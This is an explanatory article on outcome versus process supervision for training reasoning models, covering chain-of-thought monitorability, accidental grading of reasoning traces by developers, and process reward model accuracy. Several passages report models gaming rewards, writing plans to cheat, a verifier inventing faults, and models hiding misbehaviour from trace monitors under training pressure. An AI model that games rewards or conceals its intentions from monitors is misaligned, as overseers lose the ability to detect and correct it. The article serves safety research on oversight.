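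For *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot combined automatic checks with a reward from the model's own critique of its work, which extended RL to open-ended tasks. For *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026), it similarly used a rule-based outcome reward for reasoning and agent tasks with checkable solutions, and had language models judge general tasks on qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail. Moonshot also added these judgements to the automatic rewards in some settings, including coding and search, and used several alternative sets of criteria to make the judgements harder to game.

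Developers who reward results often let some features of the reasoning affect the reward as well. In alternating phases of training, Moonshot withheld the reward for a correct answer if the solution exceeded a length limit, but only on problems the model already solved often enough. In tests on an earlier model, this shortened output by 25–30% with little effect on performance, and the model repeated its checks less often. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which slightly reduced its coding performance. DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but based the safety reward on the reasoning too.

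This evidence comes from two companies that publish unusually detailed reports. OpenAI has not said what reward it used to train o1, so its models may plausibly fit the same pattern, but that is an inference.

### Lucky answers and uncheckable tasks

Outcome supervision can reward lucky guesses and bad reasoning. R1's science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the full accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Another DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), calls final answers an unreliable measure of reasoning for this reason. It reports that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and judged flawed proofs correct.

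Many tasks also have no answer that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example and calls scaling up pure RL on such tasks an open challenge. For these tasks, DeepSeek relied on examples checked by people and used RL only briefly.

Developers increasingly use rubrics instead, which are lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade a response. By August 2026 there was enough research on rubrics to warrant a survey, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which cites work on how models game them. Rubrics extend RL to more tasks, but they lack the simple, reliable checker that made the case for rewarding results so strong.

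Proofs are a difficult case for outcome supervision because the result to be judged is the reasoning itself. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had experts score proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. They trained a verifier to predict these scores, then used its predictions to reward a model that writes proofs. The model gets one score for the whole proof, but the score depends on whether the reasoning is sound. In that sense DeepSeek had returned to judging the process, and to using a trained model to assign the reward.

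The verifier had the same weakness as other models trained on results. It could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing faults. The researchers trained a second judge to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. When they added this judge's assessment to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

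The final model checked and revised its own proofs, using a large amount of computation. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

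## The case for leaving the written reasoning unrewarded

A reasoning trace can be useful even to someone who doesn't care how good its steps are, because it may show what the model is trying to do. A person or a second model can read it for signs that the model is cheating at its task or misleading its user. Researchers call this chain-of-thought monitoring, and they call a trace monitorable if reading it helps predict how the model will behave. Some of them want developers not to base rewards on the trace. They argue that a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write such reasoning whatever it is doing.

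### Why a trace might show a model's intentions

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known version of this argument. Its dozens of authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, but wrote as individuals.

Proponents argue that under outcome supervision, where the reward depends only on the final answer, the trace only has to help produce that answer, much like the network's internal activations. It doesn't have to look good to anyone, so it can contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. Older chat models, which reasoned in writing only when a prompt told them to, had learned to make all their output look helpful and harmless, so their reasoning was less trustworthy. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*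 (2025) compares a reasoning model's trace to private thought, which nobody punishes.

One reason a model would write down its intentions is that hard tasks may force it to. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a word fragment. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. People can usually follow that text because models learn to write from human language, but there is no guarantee that people will always be able to.

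Monitoring also works because models often reason in writing out of habit, even when they don't need to. Some have stated a plan to cheat in words as plain as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues consider habit a weaker basis for monitoring than necessity, since later training could remove it, and they don't know how much of monitoring's success so far depends on it. The need to reason in writing is also an incomplete basis, because some harmful actions take little reasoning and a model may write down only part of the reasoning it does.

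If a developer penalises a model whenever its trace contains a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that penalising undesirable thoughts improved behaviour when the training pressure was light, but that stronger pressure could leave the misbehaviour in place while removing signs of it from the trace. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong optimisation pressure on the traces of its most advanced kind of model (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Most Forbidden Technique*), though it hoped later research would find a way to train traces directly without this drawback.

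### Which kinds of process supervision this rules out

Korbak and colleagues count any reward computed from the trace as direct pressure, whether it favours shorter reasoning, valid steps, a certain style or inoffensive content. That includes ordinary process supervision of a private trace. Rewarding valid algebra seems less likely than penalising suspicious thoughts to make a model hide a bad motive, but it still teaches the model to write for a grader. Korbak and colleagues warn that process supervision might make traces less faithful but don't reject it outright, adding that it could also make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks that are hard to evaluate.

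Grading the steps of a visible answer doesn't cause the same conflict. A reasoning model usually writes a trace and then a separate answer, which can have steps of its own. A grader can mark every line of a finished proof without seeing the trace that led to it, and an overseer can approve or reject an agent's actions without reading its trace. Holden Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision, in which auditors judge proposals and ignore how the system arrived at them, is therefore compatible with leaving the trace unrewarded. Ought's version is harder to reconcile with this, because people supervise the reasoning itself at short intervals.

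Bowen Baker is an author of both *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the 2023 paper that argued for step labels, and the 2025 paper on monitorability. Two more of the 2023 authors, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, endorsed the later paper. The two papers are consistent because the 2023 experiments did not use step labels to train the policy. But OpenAI had also promoted using them that way, which the 2025 paper warns could have a downside.

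Korbak and colleagues ask developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports released with new models), and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. These recommendations are more moderate than a ban. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. If process supervision greatly improved a model's alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly, a developer might reasonably accept the loss.

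They make no recommendation on whether users should see traces. Users who see them could report problems, but a company whose traces are public has legal and reputational reasons to train the traces to look safe.

### Pressure that comes through the answer

Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't isolate it from training, because one network writes both the trace z and the output o for a problem x. If the reward R depends only on the output, basic RL makes this average update:

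E[ R(o) × ( ∇ log π(z|x) + ∇ log π(o|x, z) ) ]

As before, ∇ log π is the change to the network's weights that makes a piece of text more likely. The first term reinforces the traces that led to well-rewarded outputs. The second reinforces the outputs, but it changes weights that also produce the traces. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that sound cautious and polite, the traces may therefore become cautious and polite too.

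Korbak and colleagues describe less direct ways that training can shape the traces. People who rate answers may see the traces and be swayed by them, and a reward model trained on their ratings will pass on that influence even if it never reads a trace. Developers may also use traces to find and fix training tasks that reward cheating. Over several generations of models, this could favour cheating that leaves no sign in the trace. OpenAI adds that length limits encourage models to write down less of their reasoning.

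Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that indirect pressure already matters a good deal. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, he guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into traces than OpenAI's do. He suggests this is because Anthropic's models don't separate the trace sharply from the answer and sometimes think in the answer, where rewards apply. This is an outsider's guess, but if it is right, keeping graders away from the trace gives only partial protection.

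### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid basing rewards on reasoning traces, and both have accidentally failed to do so. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that it does not train against monitors that read traces or activations, with two exceptions. First, it deliberately used filters with access to traces to select some of the older models' transcripts that the new model learned to imitate. Second, a technical error gave the reward code access to traces in about 8% of RL episodes (single attempts at a training task). The error affected computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks, and it had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

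Redwood Research argued that Anthropic could have caught this error with little effort by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. At an error rate of 8%, such a sample would include at least one exposed trace with more than 99.9% probability. An earlier error in training Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For rare errors, Redwood suggested an automated test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes.

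Anthropic kept finding more leaks. Its August 2026 risk report, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives these estimates of the share of training episodes affected:

| Model | Episodes with an exposed trace |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

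Mowshowitz treats these figures as lower bounds, because Anthropic had believed several times that it had removed almost every leak. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had changed how Mythos Preview reasons. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed the exposure had substantially reduced monitorability, though it saw no sign that traces had become less faithful.

Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, but OpenAI then found that some of its own graders had seen reasoning traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small, because seeing the traces had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant.

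The independent assessment in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Its author wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the added concern about deploying the affected models. The rest comes from the scale of training. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the trace changed 1% of the grader's scores. If the whole run covered ten trillion word fragments, which is the reviewer's guess, the affected text could amount to:

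1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion word fragments

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded traces. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than any of its released models did, and the properties OpenAI examined did not change substantially. This is some evidence that small amounts of direct pressure can be harmless, but the reviewer points out that some properties may change faster than others. For instance, rare remarks about a model's goals could disappear without affecting an average score.

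DeepSeek, by contrast, deliberately included R1's reasoning in its safety reward. People can read R1's traces, so harmful instructions in a trace could do as much damage as those in an answer. As a result, a harmless-looking trace from R1 is weaker evidence of harmless intentions. Moonshot's penalty for long solutions also counts as direct pressure under Korbak and colleagues' definition, although its purpose was to save computation.

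### Can a trace stay informative if nobody trains it?

A trace may become less useful even if it is never rewarded. Korbak and colleagues worry that models will drift away from readable language as RL is scaled up, and that new architectures will reason at length without writing anything. In December 2025 OpenAI reported no material loss of monitorability over two of its largest RL runs. But *GPT-6 Astra*'s system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), reports lower monitorability than in earlier models, even though OpenAI describes preserving it as a core goal of its research. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) likewise found that a model with more control over its trace revealed less in it without being told to.

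If leaving the trace alone isn't enough, developers may have to train it to be informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a way to do this without telling the model what its trace should say. They sample several traces and outputs for the same problem, then measure how much each trace helps to predict the output that followed it:

reward for trace i = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ log π(oᵢ|x, zᵢ) − log( average over k of π(oᵢ|x, zₖ) ) ]

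Here |oᵢ| is the length of the output, and the average is over all the traces sampled for the problem. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the part in square brackets is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after every trace, the reward would be zero, because the trace would not help predict the output.

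A model could raise this reward by inventing a private code, so the method also penalises changes to the outputs that follow from a given trace. Training concentrates on the least informative traces. It does not use any monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

To test the method, Anwar and colleagues first trained one of OpenAI's open models to write shorter traces, which made the traces less complete. The method then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on a set of hard science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability. A language model rated monitorability, so the results depend on its judgement.

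The proposal breaks the rule against rewarding the trace, but it preserves the rule's purpose, because the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look virtuous. Its weakness is that a trace can predict an output without explaining it. A trace that stated the answer in advance would score well without showing why the model chose it.

### What research should come next

Korbak and colleagues want researchers to find out how much direct and indirect pressure can be put on a trace before monitoring becomes less effective, and to build better monitors and tests. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test datasets for this purpose. Anwar and colleagues propose adding a training stage dedicated to monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that reading traces will probably never be easier than it is now and that developers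 urgently need other methods. Redwood Research also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, since indirect pressure and imitation of older models' outputs may do more harm.

Supporters of outcome supervision prioritize extending reliable checking to tasks such as writing, while advocates of process supervision see those tasks as the reason to keep working on step feedback. Leading models' success with outcome rewards shows that step rewards aren't necessary for strong mathematical reasoning, but it doesn't help with training a model to make thirty-year forecasts. It also makes the worry about gamed results more pressing, because more of the training now depends on results.

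Process supervision therefore still deserves research, but it is now better applied to an agent's actions or the steps of a visible answer than to the private trace. Feedback there can address gaming and uncheckable tasks while leaving the trace available to monitors. Rewarding the trace itself makes it less reliable as evidence, so the benefit has to be large enough to justify that loss. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of process supervision would meet this condition.

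## Can reasoning steps be scored accurately?

Process supervision depends on step scores that are usually right, whether the steps are in a private trace or a visible answer. DeepSeek dropped process reward models (PRMs) partly because it had trouble determining whether a step is correct. Other researchers have measured this difficulty, mostly on short solutions to mathematics problems, and found that accuracy depends heavily on where the training labels come from.

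### From steps to a single score

A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model, which is then trained to read a problem and a written solution and predict a label, instead of the next word, at the end of each step. Uesato and colleagues trained their model to produce the word "correct" or "incorrect". Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, replaced the part of the network that predicts words with one that outputs a single number. A language model reads from left to right, so a step's score cannot depend on later steps, and one pass over the solution gives all the scores.

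Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model puts less probability on the right label. For a solution with K steps:

loss = − Σ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ], summed over steps i = 1 to K

Here yᵢ is 1 if step i is labeled "correct" and 0 if it is labeled "incorrect", and rᵢ is the model's predicted probability that the step is correct. A correct step adds 0.11 to the loss if the model scores it at 0.9 and 2.3 if the model scores it at 0.1. An outcome reward model (ORM) can use the same loss with one label for the whole solution.

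To compare solutions, developers have to turn the step scores into one number. The two usual choices are the product of the scores and the lowest score:

| Solution | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps at 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Many scores slightly below 1 lower the product but not the minimum, so the product slightly favours short solutions. The two rules can therefore rank solutions differently. For example, a five-step solution with four steps scored 1 and one scored 0.6 has a product of 0.6, which is higher than the twenty-step solution's, but its minimum is much lower. The choice of rule changed Lightman and colleagues' results by less than a percentage point. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses both rules in its evaluation, taking the product for models that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for models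 that output other kinds of score.

Neither the product nor the minimum of the step scores suits a PRM that estimates the chance of eventual success. Suppose its scores for three steps are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The product is 0.375, although the estimated chance of success after the last step is 1. That last score already takes the earlier steps into account. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score alone worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a language model.

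### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution, and chose problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong so that the labels would cover more mistakes. The problems were grade-school level and annotators could consult a reference solution, but the researchers still discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous. This left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

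PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, is about 80 times as large, with some 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Its labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method. The instructions defined three labels:

- A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify.
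- A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Any other step is negative.

In the first phase, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. This often led to long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, a model wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

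Stopping at the first error avoids having to judge the steps that follow it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a step that finds x = 2 when x should be 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but uses the wrong number, so people can reasonably disagree about whether those later steps are correct.

Before starting the second phase, each labeller had to answer 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. The researchers then mixed more test questions into the work and removed labellers whose quality fell too low.

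They also chose solutions that would teach the PRM the most. Labelling an obviously bad solution adds little information, so they looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly despite their wrong final answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. They repeated this search for ten rounds, retraining the PRM on the new labels each time. Only 13% of the solutions from this phase ended correctly, but 74% of their individual steps were correct. In a smaller simulation that used a large PRM in place of the labellers, this selection method made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

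Human labels are less reliable on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, but even they hesitated over olympiad problems until they received reference solutions. Three annotators judged each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of the five annotators agreed. The first three annotators had agreed on 67% of the remaining flawed solutions to grade-school problems, but on only 48% of those to the hardest olympiad problems.

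### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with rollouts from a second language model, the completer. It defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

Suppose six of eight rollouts started just before a step succeed, but only one of eight started just after it does. The estimated chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.125, which suggests that the step seriously harmed the solution. This change is an estimate of the step's advantage. The step's soft label is 0.125, but its hard label is still 1 because one rollout succeeded. The step might still be sound if it begins a method that the completer handles badly.

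Extra rollouts make soft labels more precise, but they can make hard labels worse. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, it has a 19% chance of passing the step as correct with four rollouts and a 56% chance with sixteen. *Math-Shepherd* reports this pattern on 160 hand-labelled steps from grade-school problems. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with four rollouts and became less accurate with more, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones.

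The method also takes a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution needs 80 rollouts at eight per step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which needs fewer rollouts because it finds the first error by binary search. It runs rollouts from the middle of a solution that reached a wrong answer. If any of them succeeds, the first half is presumably sound, so the search moves to the second half; otherwise it moves to the first half. For a solution with M steps and k rollouts at each point checked, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM. With sixteen steps and eight rollouts per point, that means 32 rollouts instead of 128.

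OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and reuses them. It prioritizes wrong answers that branch off from partial solutions with a high success rate, which is similar to having people label convincing mistakes. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 for the step-by-step method. But the search relies on the rollouts to show correctly which half of a solution contains the first error, and it needs a reference answer for every problem.

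Some developers avoid rollouts by using changes in an ORM's confidence. *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on final answers, then measured the relative change in its score after each new step. In the example above, a fall from 0.75 to 0.125 is a change of −83%. With a threshold of −50%, the method would mark that step and everything after it as incorrect. It detected arithmetic errors well, with an F1 score (a balance of missed errors and false alarms) of 0.86 to 0.89, but these errors were equations whose two sides didn't match, which a calculator can also find.

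### Comparing the labels

The ProcessBench test of Zheng and colleagues made it possible to compare these sources of labels directly. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four datasets: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. A model must find the first wrong step in each solution or conclude that there is none. If it is right on a share a of the flawed solutions and a share b of the correct ones, its score is:

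F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that approves everything gets every correct solution right but scores zero overall, because a is zero.

In January 2025 Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs of the same size, about seven billion parameters, on labels from different sources:

| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 |
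| A language model that judges each step | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison, because they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. The human labels in PRM800K come from different solutions, so the labels may not explain all of their advantage. Still, the PRM trained on them did best with the least data. Although trained only on MATH problems, it generalised well, scoring 50.7 on OlympiadBench against 19.4 for the better of the two PRMs trained on rollouts. Rollouts gave the best result only on GSM8K, where a completer can usually finish a sound solution.

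When the researchers used the same PRMs to choose among eight solutions, a test that checks only final answers, the order partly reversed, with rollout labels slightly ahead. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, treats recognising right answers and finding wrong steps as different abilities that need separate tests.

The difference matters most when a solution reaches the right answer through a mistake, as Tyrion's did. Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. In these flawed Omni-MATH solutions, Math-Shepherd's PRM found the first error 15% of the time, and the PRM trained on human labels found it 28% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions,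 which suggests that their scores depended mainly on the answer.

To address this, Zhang and colleagues combined rollouts with a language model's judgement and kept only the solutions where both methods found the same error. This discarded about 60% of one dataset, but a PRM trained on the remainder did as well as one trained on the language model's labels for the whole dataset. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. Zhang and colleagues think this is because soft labels give many correct steps a score below 1, which blurs the line between right and wrong. Luo and colleagues had found the opposite with unfiltered rollouts. Their PRM classified 70% of steps correctly when trained on soft labels, compared with 63% for hard labels.

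With more data, the filtered approach raised a 7-billion-parameter PRM's F1 score to 73.5. The PRM also found the first error in 56% of the Omni-MATH solutions that had correct answers but wrong steps. A 72-billion-parameter model reached an overall F1 score of 78.3.

Unfiltered rollout labels still perform poorly in later work. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a PRM trained on them averages 27.7 on ProcessBench, and the paper's alternative, which favours steps that move a model towards the reference answer, does consistently better. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

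### Step scores without step labels

An ORM may learn something about steps even though nobody labels them. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, turned this possibility into a method, the implicit PRM. They defined the reward for a whole solution y as a comparison of two language models:

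r(y) = β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training raises r for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the others. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step:

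score of step t = β log [ π(yₜ | earlier steps) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier steps) ]

The researchers set β to 0.05, so a step scores about +0.035 if it is twice as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, and about −0.035 if it is half as likely.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these scores is an exact kind of average of r over all the ways the reference model could finish the solution:

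total up to step t = β log E[ e^(r(y)/β) ]

This average lies between the ordinary mean of r and its maximum, which correspond to perfect soft and hard labels. The method therefore gets the equivalent of unlimited rollouts without running any, whereas collecting rollout labels and training on them took about 39 times as much computation as training an ORM. But the equation only describes the reward that the model has learned. It would hold even if training had gone badly, so it doesn't show that the reward is accurate.

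Implicit PRMs did poorly on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues tested two that other researchers had released, and both scored about 31. On GSM8K, both PRMs marked an error in more than half of the error-free solutions. Implicit PRMs did well in Yuan and colleagues' own tests, but those tests measured how often the PRM chose a solution with the right final answer.

Gadetsky and colleagues also use no step labels. They train a PRM on a language model's probabilities for where the first error in a solution lies. No outside information corrects the language model's mistakes, so its ability to judge solutions limits the PRM.

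### Writing a critique first

The PRMs described so far output a score immediately. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes them from generative PRMs, which write an analysis of the step before giving a verdict. This lets the model redo a calculation or test a claim, but requires generating more text. GenPRM and ThinkPRM, both from 2025, work this way, but they analyse each step without using their verdicts on earlier steps.

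Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, give the model those verdicts and also the rest of the solution. For each step, GPRM writes four short checks:

1. Is the step consistent with what came before?
2. Do later steps make reasonable use of it?
3. Is it logically and computationally correct?
4. Does it still serve the original problem?

GPRM then marks the step correct or incorrect and adds the verdict to the history used for the next step. Its developers first trained it to imitate a stronger model's analyses of solutions, some of which contained deliberately inserted errors. They then trained it on difficult examples from PRM800K, using GRPO with an outcome-based reward, so outcome supervision helped train a process supervisor.

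Better labels have improved scores more than critiques have. GenPRM, which writes critiques and has seven billion parameters, scores 74.3 on ProcessBench. A PRM of the same size that the Qwen team trained on filtered labels scores 73.5 without writing critiques. Math-Shepherd's PRM, also the same size, scores 42 points lower than the Qwen team's.

### Current accuracy

PRMBench is a second widely used test, and it covers more kinds of fault. It groups them into simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, so that a PRM also has to notice problems such as redundant steps. A language model inserted the errors and people checked them, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models. Its final score is the ordinary average of two F1 scores, as *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, so it isn't comparable with a ProcessBench score. These results come from Zhang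 and colleagues and the *GPRM* team:

| Model | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B (rollout labels) | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B (human labels) | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B (filtered labels) | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| GPRM, 14B | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B (filtered labels) | 78.3 | not reported |
| OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to find errors | 87.9 | 68.8 |

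The best ProcessBench score in the table belongs to a general reasoning model from 2024 that was not specially trained as a PRM. General models have become far better at mathematics since then, so the strongest ones probably score higher now. GPRM's lead on PRMBench may be partly due to its training on inserted errors, which resemble those in the test.

The choice of threshold can also affect results. A PRM that outputs arbitrary numbers needs a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the threshold that works best on ProcessBench's own MATH problems, which inflates the scores on that part of the test. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which extends step-error testing to nine areas of logic and science, sets its thresholds on separate development data.

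Another recent test, VisualProcessBench, covers problems with images. It has 26,950 human step labels on 2,866 solutions, as *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses this test for a PRM that also estimates how far to trust each of its scores, and marks down the doubtful ones:

adjusted score = μ − 0.5 × √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

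μ is the ordinary step score and κ is the learned reliability. A step with a score of 0.8 drops to 0.70 if κ is 3, but only to 0.78 if κ is 99.

### Long traces and corrected mistakes

The solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps, and a language model adjusted their line breaks so that each step would be a complete thought. A reasoning model's trace can run to tens of thousands of words. At that length, even a very accurate PRM raises many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will flag at least one step in 99% of sound 500-step traces. Multiplying step scores to score the whole trace also fails, since a thousand scores of 0.999 multiply to only 0.37.

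Long traces also contain mistakes that the model later corrects. Suppose a model writes x = 2, notices the slip, works out that x is 3 and finishes correctly. The labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues counts the slip and everything after it as incorrect, including the correction. Rollouts have the opposite problem, because a completer that is good at catching its own mistakes will recover from most slips, which gives the wrong step a high score. As models get better at correcting themselves, rollout labels therefore become less useful for identifying wrong steps.

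*GPRM* measured how much seeing the later steps helps a model locate the first error. Without them, the model located the error in 49% of cases, misplaced it in 38% and missed it in 13%. Showing it the later steps cut the share of misplaced errors to 16%, largely because it no longer mistook exploratory detours for errors.

This makes GPRM harder to use during a search, because a developer must have the policy complete the solution before scoring a new step, which requires extra computation. Using the score as a training reward also raises a safety concern, because the later steps are partly a consequence of the step under review. Farquhar and colleagues' method protects against reward hacking only if the overseer doesn't base rewards on what an action caused.

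## Do step labels beat final-answer labels in mathematics?

Step labels cost more than final-answer labels, so a developer who cares only about performance will want better results from them. Two early experiments compared the two kinds of label in mathematics. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that both led to about the same number of right answers. A year later, OpenAI researchers found that step labels did clearly better. The models in both experiments are long out of date, but people still cite the results, which conflict less than they seem to.

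### DeepMind's experiment with grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K in several ways. The most process-based method trained the model to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. The most outcome-based method started the model with only five worked examples in its prompt, had it write its own solutions, and trained it on those with the right final answer.

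Each trained model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers chose among them in one of two ways. In majority voting, they took the most common final answer and picked a random solution that reached it. In reranking, they weighted each solution's vote by its reward model score and picked the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer. To estimate trace error, annotators checked the steps of solutions with correct final answers for 200 problems per model.

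| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer RL | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| RL against an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then RL against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

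Final-answer RL needed much less labelling than imitation, because a final answer is one to four tokens long while a full solution takes hundreds, and it produced almost as many right answers. But more of those right answers came with faulty reasoning. With majority voting, 19.8% of them had at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% for imitation. Reranking with an outcome reward model (ORM) helped both models, but the gap remained.

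The trace error rates are rough estimates because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure is an average over annotators. Counting only the solutions that both annotators faulted would give 7.9%, and including those that either faulted would give 31.7%.

Imitation also differs from final-answer RL in more than where feedback is placed, because it gives the model good solutions to copy. Comparing the two reward models on the same imitation-trained policy tests the labels more directly. The PRM did better than the ORM by 0.7 points on final answers and 0.9 on traces, which is too small a difference to show which kind of label is better. The PRM also relied on outcome labels, because the researchers had only 1,560 solutions with human step labels and so built it by adjusting the trained ORM.

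They also trained the policy with each reward model. In RL against the ORM, the policy generated 96 full solutions and learned to imitate the highest-scoring one. In RL against the PRM, it generated 96 candidates for each step, continued from the highest-scoring one, and learned to imitate the finished solution. The results were nearly identical, so this experiment gives no evidence that a policy learns better from a PRM than from an ORM.

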